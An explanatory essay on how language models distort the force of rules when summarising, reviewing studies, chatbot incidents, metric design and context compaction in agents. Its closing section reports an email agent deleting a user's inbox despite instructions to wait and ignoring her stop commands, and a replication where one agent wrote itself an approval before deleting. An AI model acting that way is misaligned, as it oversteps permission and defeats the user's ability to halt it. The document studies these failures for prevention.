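Some evidence suggests that models cut qualifiers. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of documents, one of which consists of EU laws in 24 languages. The models attached fewer modifiers to their nouns in every collection, although their summaries were longer than the human ones. Human raters also found the models' summaries less informative and less faithful to the source. But Liu and colleagues don't report which modifiers were missing, so we can't tell whether the models dropped words that change a legal duty, such as "serious" in "serious incidents",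 or only harmless ones, such as "important" in "important deadline".

### How often rewriting changes a rule

Few researchers have counted these changes directly, and the best count comes from medicine. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) prompted GPT-4 to make 20 guidelines clearer without altering their content. UK nurses use these guidelines to prepare and give injectable drugs. Three intensive-care pharmacists then compared the old and new versions of 153 subsections.

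At least one pharmacist found an omission in 30 subsections (20%), a change of meaning in 18 (12%) and an addition in 7 (5%). All three found an omission in only 8 subsections (5%), and they never all agreed on a change of meaning or an addition. The omission rate is therefore between 5% and 20%, depending on how many pharmacists must find an omission for it to count.

Some of the changes were plain mistakes, such as "hypotension" (low blood pressure) becoming "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "mg/mL" becoming "mg". Others altered the strength of a statement, for instance by weakening a safety warning or making a possible side effect sound probable. Jones and colleagues don't count these separately. The pharmacists found the new version of a guideline easier to understand in 26 of 60 ratings and the old version in 11, but they noted that the model sometimes made the text easier by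 leaving information out. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer of the plain mistakes.

Simplified consent forms show a similar trade-off. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* reports that ChatGPT-4o made liver-surgery forms from seven South Korean institutions much easier to read. But the review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that the specialists who compared the versions rated the new descriptions of risk lower.

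For legal text, the closest equivalent is FrJUDGE, a dataset of French-language insurance clauses. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, took 297 hard-to-read clauses from standard Quebec home and car insurance forms. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to rewrite each one in simple sentences and keep the meaning the same. Five law students then scored every result from 1 to 10 for how well it kept the "legal details and exceptions" without misrepresenting the law. The students looked for four types of error:

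| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The new text adds a fact. | It promises cover for a risk that the clause doesn't mention. |
| Omission | An essential fact is missing. | The maximum payout disappears. |
| Inconsistency | The new text simplifies a legal term in some places but not in others. | It alternates between "automobile" and "vehicle". |
| Confusion | The new text contradicts the original. | The clause requires the customer to report a claim as soon as possible, and the new text says otherwise. |

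The paper doesn't report how often each error type occurred, so it doesn't show how many exceptions were left out. It also has no separate type for changes in force, so a "must" that became "may" would presumably count as a confusion, as would a wrong date. The students also disagreed a great deal about the scores.

The scoring is lenient towards single errors. A student first decided whether a text was broadly accurate, imprecise or off-track, then subtracted one point per error from the top score for that category. A text that seemed broadly accurate but had lost an exception could still score 9 out of 10.

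In one of the published examples, the original clause removes an exclusion from the policy "under the following conditions", which GPT-4 Turbo rewrote as "under certain conditions". A customer who reads the new version learns that there are conditions but not that a list of them follows. The model had received only that clause and couldn't have included the list, but any tool that simplifies a contract one clause at a time has the same problem.

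Other legal evidence is less direct. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, lists inaccurate paraphrases of statutes among the models' common errors but gives no count. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, mention a US state that claims to have used AI to eliminate a third of its code. They tested models on questions drawn from a US Department of Labor publication about state laws and found accuracy far below what such projects promise. Their test measures whether models answer questions about the law correctly, not whether a simplified law keeps the duties in the original.

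Nobody seems to have published a count of how often model summaries of laws, contracts or company policies change a rule's force or drop an exception. The evidence for concern comes mostly from medical texts and from studies of related problems.

### When weak advice becomes firm

Medical guidelines often state the strength of each recommendation, which makes changes in strength easier to measure. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, took 59 recommendations on bowel cancer and colonoscopy from a European medical society and turned each into a short patient case. They asked GPT-5.2 for the best course of action in each case under current guidelines. Three specialists judged whether each answer matched the recommendation, and whether its wording matched the recommendation's strength and the quality of the evidence.

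The content was right in 54 of the 59 answers. The wording was right for 38 of the 44 strong recommendations, but for only 5 of the 15 weak ones. A typical error was to tell a doctor what they "should" or "must" do when the guideline's authors had deliberately left room for judgement. (The overall total for wording is given as 44, one more than these two figures add up to.)

Maida and colleagues provide probably the clearest measurement of models changing the strength of a norm, but they didn't measure summarisation. They didn't give the model the guideline, so its input may not have included the strength of each recommendation. They also tested only a small sample of weak recommendations, and the model answered each question only once.

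### Certainty after repeated rewriting

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave models sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports to preserve, and measured changes in how certain the sentences sounded. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding on an X-ray, and the small model Qwen3 8B presented the disease as the explanation.

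Five models paraphrased the sentences and rewrote the scientific ones as news and the medical ones for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. The share of outputs in which certainty changed ranged from 30% for GPT-5.4 nano to 49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Rates were highest for news rewriting, at up to 75%. Most models made sentences more certain about 1.5 to 2 times as often as less certain, but Llama more often made medical sentences less certain.

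Many of these changes were probably slight. People who rated a sample of the pairs often disagreed about which version was more certain, though the judge model matched their average view better than a typical single rater did. Changes were also less common in whole documents than in single sentences, affecting 15–25% of the claims in scientific abstracts and 2–5% of the sentences in medical reports. Larger models did not reliably make fewer changes. On medical paraphrases, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty 27% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 29%.

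Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first round, but the change in medical sentences kept growing. The share of medical sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. Rules often go through a similar chain, from a law to official guidance to a company policy to a chatbot's answer. An agent that summarises its own earlier context adds more rounds.

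But these results are only an analogy for what happens to rules. Expressions of certainty fall on one scale, from "possibly" to "certainly", so a rewrite can make a claim more or less certain. Deontic force has no such scale, because a prohibition is neither a stronger nor a weaker permission. Removing "may" turns "the shadow may be a tumour" into a confident claim, but it turns "a supervisor may approve a refund" into "a supervisor approves refunds", which could describe a permission, a duty or just what usually happens.

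The likely causes may not apply to rules either. Belem and colleagues suggest that models have learned the conventions of science journalism, which favours confident claims. Companies often prefer a gentler tone when writing to customers, which could weaken "must" to "should". The study didn't include legal text, so it can't show which tendency is stronger.

The results apply more directly to rules whose conditions are about belief, such as the AI Act's "reason to consider" that a system breaks the rules.

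### The modal verbs that models prefer

Models may also have their own habits in choosing modal verbs. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted words of obligation in texts by people and by models. The table gives uses per 10,000 words, averaged over news-based narratives and answers to questions. The models are GPT-4o and earlier versions of ChatGPT.

| Expression | People | Models |
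|---|---|---|
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| can't | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| cannot | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The pattern depends on the genre. In fiction, both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "must" less than people did. In student essays, GPT-4o almost never used "need to", while students used it often. When people asked for personal advice, all 11 models in another collection used fewer words of obligation overall than human advisers did.

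Hart and colleagues think the models have learned the habits of formal published writing. That seems plausible, since much of the human text in the comparison came from Reddit users and teenagers.

These models were writing freely, without a source rule to restate, so the study measures style rather than fidelity. It also doesn't count "shall" or "may", which laws often use to express duties and permissions, and it doesn't distinguish between "must" used for obligation and "must" used for certainty.

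If models have the same preferences when they restate rules, most of the changes would be harmless. "Have to" and "must" mean nearly the same thing, as do "can't" and "cannot". But replacing "should" with "need to" would turn a recommendation into a requirement. Replacing "don't have to" with "must not" would be worse, because it would forbid something the rule leaves optional. Hart and colleagues didn't test whether models make either replacement.

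### Two chatbots that permitted what the rules did not

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and its chatbot suggested that he could apply for one retroactively. Employees later told him that the airline didn't allow this, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Hong and Foster, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, add that the chatbot said he had 90 days after the flight to apply and directed him to the airline's page on bereavement travel. He paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund within a week.

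The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to Business Law Today, it awarded Moffatt about C$650 plus interest and fees, and held that customers can't be expected to check one part of a website against another. A company therefore can't excuse a wrong summary of its policy by linking to the policy itself.

Moffatt used the chatbot on 11 November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have run on older technology. The case is therefore better evidence about who is liable for a misstated rule than about how language models misstate rules, though people often cite it as an example of a language model inventing a policy. Beauchemin and colleagues also call the chatbot's answer a hallucination.

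In 2023, New York City launched a chatbot that used Microsoft's Azure AI system to help small business owners understand local rules. In 2024, the news sites The Markup and THE CITY found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot* reports that it also advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing subsidies. In both cases the chatbot presented a forbidden act as a permitted one. An employer who followed the advice on tips would have broken the law and taken workers' money.

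None of these reports explains why the chatbot gave such answers. The search may have missed the relevant law, or the model may have misread it. The model may also have relied on what it had learned about other places, since landlords in much of the United States are free to refuse tenants who pay with these subsidies.

The city kept the chatbot online after the errors became public (Offenhartz, *New York City’s AI chatbot*, 2024). Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, decided to end it to save money. At the end of that month, the city had no date for taking it down (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026), but VICE has since reported that Mamdani discontinued it.

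### Keeping the words that matter

The safest way to restate a rule is to quote the operative clause, the words that create the duty, ban or permission, and put any explanation after it. An answer to a passenger who missed a flight might read:

> Our policy says: "Agents must not refund a ticket after departure, unless the airline cancelled the flight." Your flight was not cancelled, so an agent cannot refund your ticket. A supervisor may still approve a refund, but does not have to.

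The passenger can compare the explanation with the rule, and a simple program can confirm that the quotation matches the policy word for word. The last sentence keeps the policy's "may" and makes clear what that word leaves open.

Older systems that summarised contracts did something similar because they could only copy sentences. *What to Read in a Contract* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) describes one built by the team behind the lease dataset LexDeMod. The system finds the obligations, entitlements and prohibitions of either the tenant or the landlord, ranks each group by importance, and copies out the top sentences. The team trained the ranking on three lawyers' comparisons of sentences from 11 leases. The lawyers tended to rate prohibitions as more important than obligations for tenants, and entitlements as more important than prohibitions for landlords.

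Copying prevents a "must" from becoming a "should", but it can still mislead. If a lease states an exception in a separate sentence, the ranking may select the rule but not the exception. The system also has no group for things a party need not do, so a tenant wouldn't learn from its summary that someone else has to repair the roof.

For a longer document, a table is a good way to keep the parts of each rule together. The refund policy would become:

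| Who | Force | Action | When | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | must not | refund a ticket | after departure | the airline cancelled the flight |
| Supervisor | may | approve a refund | after departure, if the airline did not cancel the flight | – |

An empty cell shows where to check whether the rule has no exception or the model missed one. The "unless" column should also include exceptions from other parts of the document, such as section 11.3 of the airline manual. A summary for the public may need a friendlier format, but its author can write it from the table.

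It is less clear how well a prompt can enforce any of this. A general request to keep the meaning isn't enough. Beauchemin and colleagues' prompt made that request, and Jones and colleagues went further by demanding a similarity score above 0.9, which GPT-4 can't calculate.

More specific instructions help, but by very different amounts. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty of the original, the share of altered scientific paraphrases fell from 51% to 40% and the share of altered news versions fell from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty mostly removed the bias towards confidence, so models made claims too weak about as often as too strong.

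Maida and colleagues had much better results when they asked GPT-5.2 to consider the strength of each recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to word its answer accordingly. The number of suitably worded answers rose from 44 to 56 out of 59. One possible reason is that the guidelines label each recommendation as strong or weak, and a model can state the label, while an ordinary sentence conveys certainty through tone. Deontic force is more like the label, because it has only a few values and the rule's wording usually indicates which one applies. A prompt that asks for the force, the bearer and the exceptions separately should therefore work better than one that asks for a faithful summary, but none of these studies tested such a prompt.

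Adding more instructions can also make the output less accurate. Jones and colleagues first based their prompts on detailed writing advice for human authors, and GPT-4 applied it too broadly, omitting some information and adding some. The final prompts left out part of that advice. An airline that wants its chatbot to preserve exceptions should probably be careful about also giving it long instructions on tone.

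## Testing whether a rewritten rule still says the same

An airline that uses a model to restate its policies may send out thousands of restatements a week, far more than its lawyers can read. It needs a program that compares each restatement with the original and flags any that change a rule. Many programs score how well a new text keeps the meaning of an old one, but most give nearly the same score when "must" becomes "may".

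### Why similarity scores miss a changed duty

The simplest score, token Jaccard, divides the number of distinct words two sentences share by the number of distinct words in both combined. If "may" is changed to "must" in "A supervisor may approve a refund in other cases", the two versions share seven of nine distinct words and score 0.78. The same change in a longer sentence would give a higher score, although the rule would have changed just as much.

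Newer scores compare embeddings. Some use one embedding per sentence. BERTScore uses one per word, pairs each word with its closest match in the other sentence, and averages the similarities, which lets it recognise synonyms. But if one word in twenty changes, the other nineteen still match almost perfectly. "May" and "must" probably also have similar embeddings, because they appear in similar sentences.

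Developers often check that a score is highest when a sentence is paired with itself and lowest when it is paired with an unrelated sentence. Baral (2026), in *LEXFLIP*, points out that these checks can't separate meaning from wording. A program that only counts shared words would also pass, because an identical sentence shares all its words with the original and an unrelated one shares very few. A better check uses pairs of sentences that have the same words but different meanings.

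### LEXFLIP

Baral took sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code, and made one small edit to each, producing 373 pairs. In 193 pairs, the edit swaps "doit" (must) and "peut" (may). Others remove a negation, exchange the insurer and the insured, multiply an amount by ten, turn "all" into "some", or swap "before" and "after". The average token Jaccard similarity between the original and edited sentences is 0.93. A grammar check removed edits that produced bad French, since a score might otherwise react to the grammar instead of the changed rule.

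Each scorer then rates three pairs: the sentence *s* with itself, *s* with its edited version *s′*, and *s* with an unrelated sentence *u* from the same statutes. If *m* is the score, then:

margin = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u))

The margin is the drop in score caused by the edit divided by the drop caused by an unrelated sentence. A scorer that ignores the edit gets 0, and one that treats the edited sentence as unrelated gets 1.

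With the French model CamemBERTv2, BERTScore has a margin of (1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193) = 0.022. It gives a sentence with the opposite legal effect almost the same score as the original.

Natural language inference (NLI) does much better. An NLI model estimates how likely one text is to entail another. Baral ran it in both directions between the original and edited sentences and kept the lower score. The margin is (0.784 − 0.265) / (0.784 − 0.010) = 0.670.

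| Scorer | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin | Correlation with law students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way NLI | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 | 0.40 |
| Prompted judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 | 0.76 |
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.30 |
| LaBSE (sentence embeddings) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 | 0.41 |
| BERTScore, FlauBERT | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.393 | 0.035 | 0.48 |
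| BERTScore, CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 | 0.29 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 | 0.64 |

BERTScore ranked the identical sentence above the edited one in every pair, so it would do perfectly on a test based only on rankings. But that ranking is of little practical use, because a threshold strict enough to reject a score of 0.982 would presumably also reject most accurate paraphrases.

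Using both directions of NLI matters. The margin was only 0.42 from the original to the edited sentence and 0.47 the other way.

NLI gives identical sentences a low score because the model often doesn't assign a high probability to a sentence entailing itself. That probability reached 99% for only 1.3% of the sentences. The usual check with identical pairs would therefore reject the only scorer whose score changes sharply when a rule changes.

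Even NLI probably has trouble detecting a change in who a rule binds. Averaged over all 13 scorers, the margin was 0.24 when "must" became "may" but only 0.035 when the insurer and the insured changed places. Even if the other 12 scorers had margins of zero on these swaps, two-way NLI's margin would be only about 0.46. Only 14 pairs tested the swap, so this is weak evidence, but it is a good reason for a person to check who each rule binds.

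### A language model as judge

Baral also asked DeepSeek's chat model to rate each pair from 1 to 10 and to deduct one point for each legal error. Identical sentences averaged 10.00 and unrelated ones 1.06. Clauses whose legal force Baral had reversed averaged 6.69, which many people would read as fairly good.

Much of this comes from the deduction rule, which counts a reversed duty as one error and so deducts little more for it than for a missing detail. In a comparison of prompts, the margin was 0.421 with the full scoring rules and 0.687 with a bare instruction that left out the list of error types, which is about as good as two-way NLI.

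The judge also scored the two directions of the swap differently, whichever prompt it received. With the scoring rules, it gave 4.72 when "must" became "may" and 8.02 when "may" became "must". Baral concludes that the judge rates how serious a change is rather than whether the two clauses are equivalent. Another reason may be that "must" implies "may", so changing "may" to "must" doesn't contradict the original clause. An airline that relied on this judge could easily accept "A supervisor must approve a refund in other cases".

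### How far the LEXFLIP results go

The edits come from templates, and no lawyer confirmed that each one changes the law, though this hardly matters for "must" and "may". A bigger problem is that NLI models learn from many examples with negations, quantifiers and opposites, so the high margin may reflect training on similar edits. The judge results come from a single model.

The test also has no harmless paraphrases for comparison. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It changed its answer almost as often, 14.1% of the time, when they merely paraphrased one sentence, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. The NLI model might likewise give a low score to any rewording, including one that keeps the rule intact. Its uncertainty about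 identical sentences makes this more likely.

Real rewrites also change many harmless words along with the important one. In *Fine-Grained Semantic Comparison of Legal Documents using LLMs*, Rykov, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) took 154 pairs of paragraphs from successive versions of Russian legal codes and asked models to mark the passages that conflict. With the rest of the text unchanged, GPT-5.2 got an F1 of 44 and Claude Opus 4.6 got 41. After the researchers paraphrased the rest, the scores fell to 30 and 23. An ordinary file-comparison tool's score fell from 40 to 8.

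These scores understate how well the models did, because a model had to mark almost exactly the same words as the human annotators. When looser matches counted, GPT-5.2 scored 51 on the paraphrased version. But paraphrasing lowered the scores, which suggests that a checker tested only on one-word edits will do worse on a chatbot's answers.

### FrJUDGE and JUDGEBERT

Another way to test a score is to compare it with human judgement. The last column of the table does this with FrJUDGE, the collection of simplified insurance clauses that five law students rated from 1 to 10.

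The students disagreed so much that their ratings are a poor standard. Pairs of students gave the same score only 26% of the time. Beauchemin and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their version of the measure treats a 9 and a 10 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 10. Baral recalculated it for an ordered scale and got 0.325, which is still low. For 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. Three students averaged 7.6 and the other two 4.3, so the two groups seem to have had different ideas of what counts as accurate.

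Baral also compared each law student's ratings with the average of the other four, and the mean correlation was 0.60. The difference in length between the original and the simplified clause predicted the students' average rating about as well, with a correlation of 0.64, better than any of the embedding or NLI scores. According to Baral, omission was the most common error, each error lowered the rating by a point, and text with omissions tends to be shorter.

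Length doesn't show whether a rewrite kept a duty, since "doit" and "peut" have the same number of letters. Across the 13 scorers, correlation with the students' ratings was only weakly related to margin (a rank correlation of 0.24, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.75). A company that chose its checker by agreement with these ratings could pick one that doesn't distinguish "must" from "may".

JUDGEBERT, the score that Beauchemin and colleagues trained on FrJUDGE, has the same problem. Its correlation with the students' ratings is 0.74, against 0.46 for the best existing score they tested. But it was trained on the same kind of ratings, so it may have learned to detect missing text. Baral didn't include it in the LEXFLIP test, so nobody seems to know how swapping a modal verb affects it.

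The paper's strongest claims for JUDGEBERT apply only to a second version, whose training data also included identical and unrelated pairs. That version always passes both checks, which the first version always fails. The second version's correlation of 0.97 was measured on test data that also contains such easy pairs, and including them raises BERTScore's correlation from 0.46 to 0.94.

### RePASs and obligation coverage

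Scoring an answer drawn from several passages is harder, because the answer has no single original to match. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RIRAG*, developed a score for this called RePASs. They tested it on ObliQA, a set of 27,869 questions about the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, which GPT-4 wrote from the rules. RePASs has three parts:

- Entailment (E): for each sentence in the answer, an NLI model finds the source sentence that supports it best. E is the average of these probabilities.
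- Contradiction (C): the same calculation with the source sentence that most contradicts the answer.
- Obligation coverage (OC): a classifier finds the source sentences that state obligations. An obligation counts as covered if some sentence in the answer entails it with a probability above 0.7. OC is the share of obligations covered.

RePASs = (E − C + OC + 1) / 3

Obligation coverage is a good idea because it penalises an answer for leaving out a duty even if everything in the answer is true, but it can miss a lost exception. If an answer says, "Agents must not refund a ticket after departure," that ban applies in every case where the original rule applies, and in some others, so it entails the original and counts as covering it. The entailment part of the score should fall, because the policy doesn't support an unconditional ban, but it is only one of three parts. The supervisor's permission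 isn't an obligation, so an answer can presumably omit it without losing coverage.

The formula is also generous. An answer that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and that covers no obligations, still scores 0.33.

Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024) showed in *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* how easy it is to exploit the RePASs score. One of their systems for a 2025 competition based on this task used RePASs's own classifier to find the obligations in the retrieved passages, then joined them together as the answer. It scored 0.947, while answers by human experts had scored 0.859. Two other teams scored about 0.97, and Chasandras and colleagues suspect that systems that beat the experts may also be exploiting the score.

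The copied sentences keep their "must" and "may", but a bank can't tell from a list of every obligation in ten passages which ones apply to its question. When the team had GPT-4o mini turn each obligation into part of an answer, the score fell to 0.562. A third system scored 0.639. It wrote several answers, kept the one with the best score and then repaired it.

The table gives the separate parts for several kinds of answer. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini come from *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts* (Rayo, de la Rosa and Garrido, 2025), and those for Qwen and the smaller DeepSeek model come from *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026). The studies used different questions and search systems, so small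 differences between their results mean little.

| Answers | Entailment | Contradiction | Obligation coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (Gokhan and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Copied obligations | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
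| Qwen2.5 7B, without the passages | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

(The experts have 0.81 here and 0.859 in the competition paper because the two papers report different figures for them.)

Qwen scored almost as well without the passages as with them. Deußer and colleagues read some of the answers it wrote without them and found plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing. Qwen's answers without the passages also had the lowest contradiction score in the table, far below the experts', because a vague sentence is hard to contradict. "Refunds are generally unavailable after departure" would score low for the same reason.

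Only obligation coverage clearly separated the two sets of answers, so anyone who uses RePASs should report its parts separately. But low coverage doesn't prove that a model left out obligations that mattered, because the retrieved passages often contain obligations that have nothing to do with the question, and a good answer leaves those out. The models in the table are also small or old, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current large model would omit.

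### A test for a company's own policies

A company can test its own checker with a few dozen clauses from its policies. The work has five steps:

1. For each clause, write an altered version for every one of the six distortions that fits it. Someone who knows the policy should confirm that each edit really changes the rule.
2. Write a harmless paraphrase for each altered version, changing about the same number of words.
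3. Run the checker on both sets, in both directions, and keep the lower score for each pair.
4. Choose a threshold that catches most of the altered clauses without flagging too many of the paraphrases.
5. Run the checker on the model's real restatements. Have a person compare every flagged clause with the original, along with a random sample of the others.

The table uses the refund policy to show why one direction isn't enough. The answers follow logic, except in the last row, where they follow everyday English.

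| Distortion | Does the original imply the new rule? | Does the new rule imply the original? | A harmless paraphrase for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Must not" becomes "need not" | yes | no | Agents are not allowed to refund … |
| "May" becomes "must" | no | yes | A supervisor is allowed to approve … |
| Exception dropped | no | yes | … except where the airline cancelled the flight. |
| Condition widened | no | yes | … once the departure time has passed … |
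| Bearer swapped | no | no | In other cases, a supervisor may approve … |
| "Must not" becomes "should not" | yes | no | Agents are forbidden to refund … |

Checking only whether the policy supports the new text would miss the first and last distortions, and checking only whether the new text still contains the old rule would miss three others. Every distortion fails at least one of these checks, so a perfect checker that used both would catch all six. The test shows how many mistakes real NLI models make.

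The checker should compare whole provisions rather than single sentences, because a good restatement often splits a long sentence in two, and neither half alone implies the original.

Testing a checker on paraphrases matters as much as testing it on distortions, because a checker that flags 90% of the altered clauses is of little use if it also flags 85% of the paraphrases. This is a realistic worry, since *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found that many of six common scores for checking summaries react inconsistently to edits that keep the meaning. Two of the six are versions of SummaC, which is based on NLI.

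Results should also be reported separately for each distortion. More than half of the pairs in LEXFLIP swap "must" and "may", so a good overall result could hide a failure to notice a swapped bearer.

Other legal benchmarks use parts of this design. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) filters its edited contract clauses automatically and then has experts review them. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests models that decide criminal cases, using some edits that should change the decision and some that shouldn't. For edits that should change the decision, its formula counts any change of answer as a success, even a change to another wrong answer. A reviewer of flagged clauses should therefore record what changed as well as whether anything did.

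A company could use a language model instead of an NLI model in step 3. Baral's results suggest asking it whether the two clauses require, forbid and allow the same things for the same people, rather than having it score them on a scale that deducts points.

### What zero errors in 100 clauses shows

Suppose a reviewer compares 100 randomly chosen restatements with the originals and finds no changed rules. If the model changed 3% of all rules, the chance of finding none in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The airline can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%.

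A model that passes could still have an error rate just under 3%, which would mean almost 300 changed rules a month at 10,000 restatements. A model with a 1% rate would change 100 rules a month and would pass the same test 37% of the time. The reviewer would need about 300 clauses without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

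The result is even weaker for any particular kind of rule. If only 20 of the 100 clauses contain an exception and the model keeps all 20, it could still be dropping up to 14% of exceptions. It makes sense to include extra clauses with exceptions and report their results separately.

The 3% upper limit assumes that the reviewer notices every changed rule. If reviewers notice only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3.7%. They may well notice even fewer, since the pharmacists who checked GPT-4's rewritten drug guidelines often disagreed about omissions.

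Small samples also limit other results. Fan and Yao found 95% accuracy in 66 extracted obligations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 87.5% to 98.4%.

A clean result applies only to the documents, prompt and model version tested. An airline should repeat the test whenever one of these changes and include some new clauses each time, because a prompt adjusted until it passes on 100 familiar clauses may do worse on the rest of the manual.

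## Keeping prohibitions and conditions through long sessions

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands on its owner's computer, to go through her email. Yue is Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", according to Fortune (2026). By her own account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting her inbox anyway. She typed "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, then ran to the computer to stop it.

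The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the program that runs an agent makes room by replacing the earlier part of a session with a shorter version, usually a summary. She says the summary left out her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) makes clear that this is her own interpretation. She had also deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and she told another user that she might have missed one (Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new orders to stop.

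In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with 460 emails and an agent based on the model gpt-oss-120b. They asked the agent to suggest deletions and added "don't act until I tell you to". A script answered every pause with a message like "keep going" and never approved a deletion. The program compacted the session once, at 100,000 tokens.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. These sessions came from 20 runs, each continued five times with a different message, so the result before compaction comes from 20 runs. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept it. One summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which made "keep going" sound like an order to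 delete.

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number to 13. In one of those sessions, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email.

### What happens during compaction

A model can only take in a limited number of tokens at once. Most agent programs deal with a session that is about to exceed this limit in roughly the same way:

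1. The program counts the tokens as the session grows. It usually starts compaction at 90–95% of the limit, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
2. It sends the session to a model, usually the one doing the work, and asks for a summary.
3. It discards the old messages and starts a new context with the summary. It often keeps the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and sometimes the last few turns.
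4. The agent continues from there. At the next compaction, the model summarises the first summary together with everything that has happened since.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the summaries of 100,000-token sessions were on average 182 times shorter than the sessions. The summaries also hardly grow as sessions get longer. One model wrote about 670 tokens for a 10,000-token session and about 860 for a 100,000-token session, so each instruction in the longer session competed with far more material for space in the summary.

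Suppose an airline employee gives an agent this job:

> Work through the refund claims in this folder. Don't pay any claim over $200 until I have approved it.

After 150 claims, the summary might be:

> Goal: process the refund claims. 150 of 400 done. Next: check and pay the remaining claims.

The agent can work from this summary without any trouble, and it may well pay a $900 claim without asking.

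Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without the limits, but it needs them to do the task correctly. Another likely reason is that the goal comes up in almost every message, as the agent opens and pays claims, while a limit that the agent has obeyed may appear only in the sentence that set it.

The wording of the summary request also matters, but it doesn't fully explain the losses. Anthropic's standard prompt asks for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." and doesn't mention constraints. OpenClaw's prompt has a separate heading for them, but three quarters of the summaries still lost the instruction when Wang and colleagues used that prompt in the inbox experiment.

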